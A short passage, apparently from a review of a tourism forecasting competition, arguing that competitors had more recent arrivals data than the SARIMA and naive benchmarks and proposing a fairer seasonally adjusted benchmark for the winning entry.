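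The competitors also had more recent information than the benchmarks. SARIMA and the naive forecast used arrivals up to February 2023, when Chinese travel abroad had barely restarted, while the teams could follow the recovery until the end of July. In the example series, a naive forecast for month 12 is 37 points too low when made in month 1 and 15 points too low when made in month 6, so five more months of data cut the error by 60% with the same method. A stronger benchmark for the winning entry would carry forward that entry's own estimate for June 2023, adjusted for the season.
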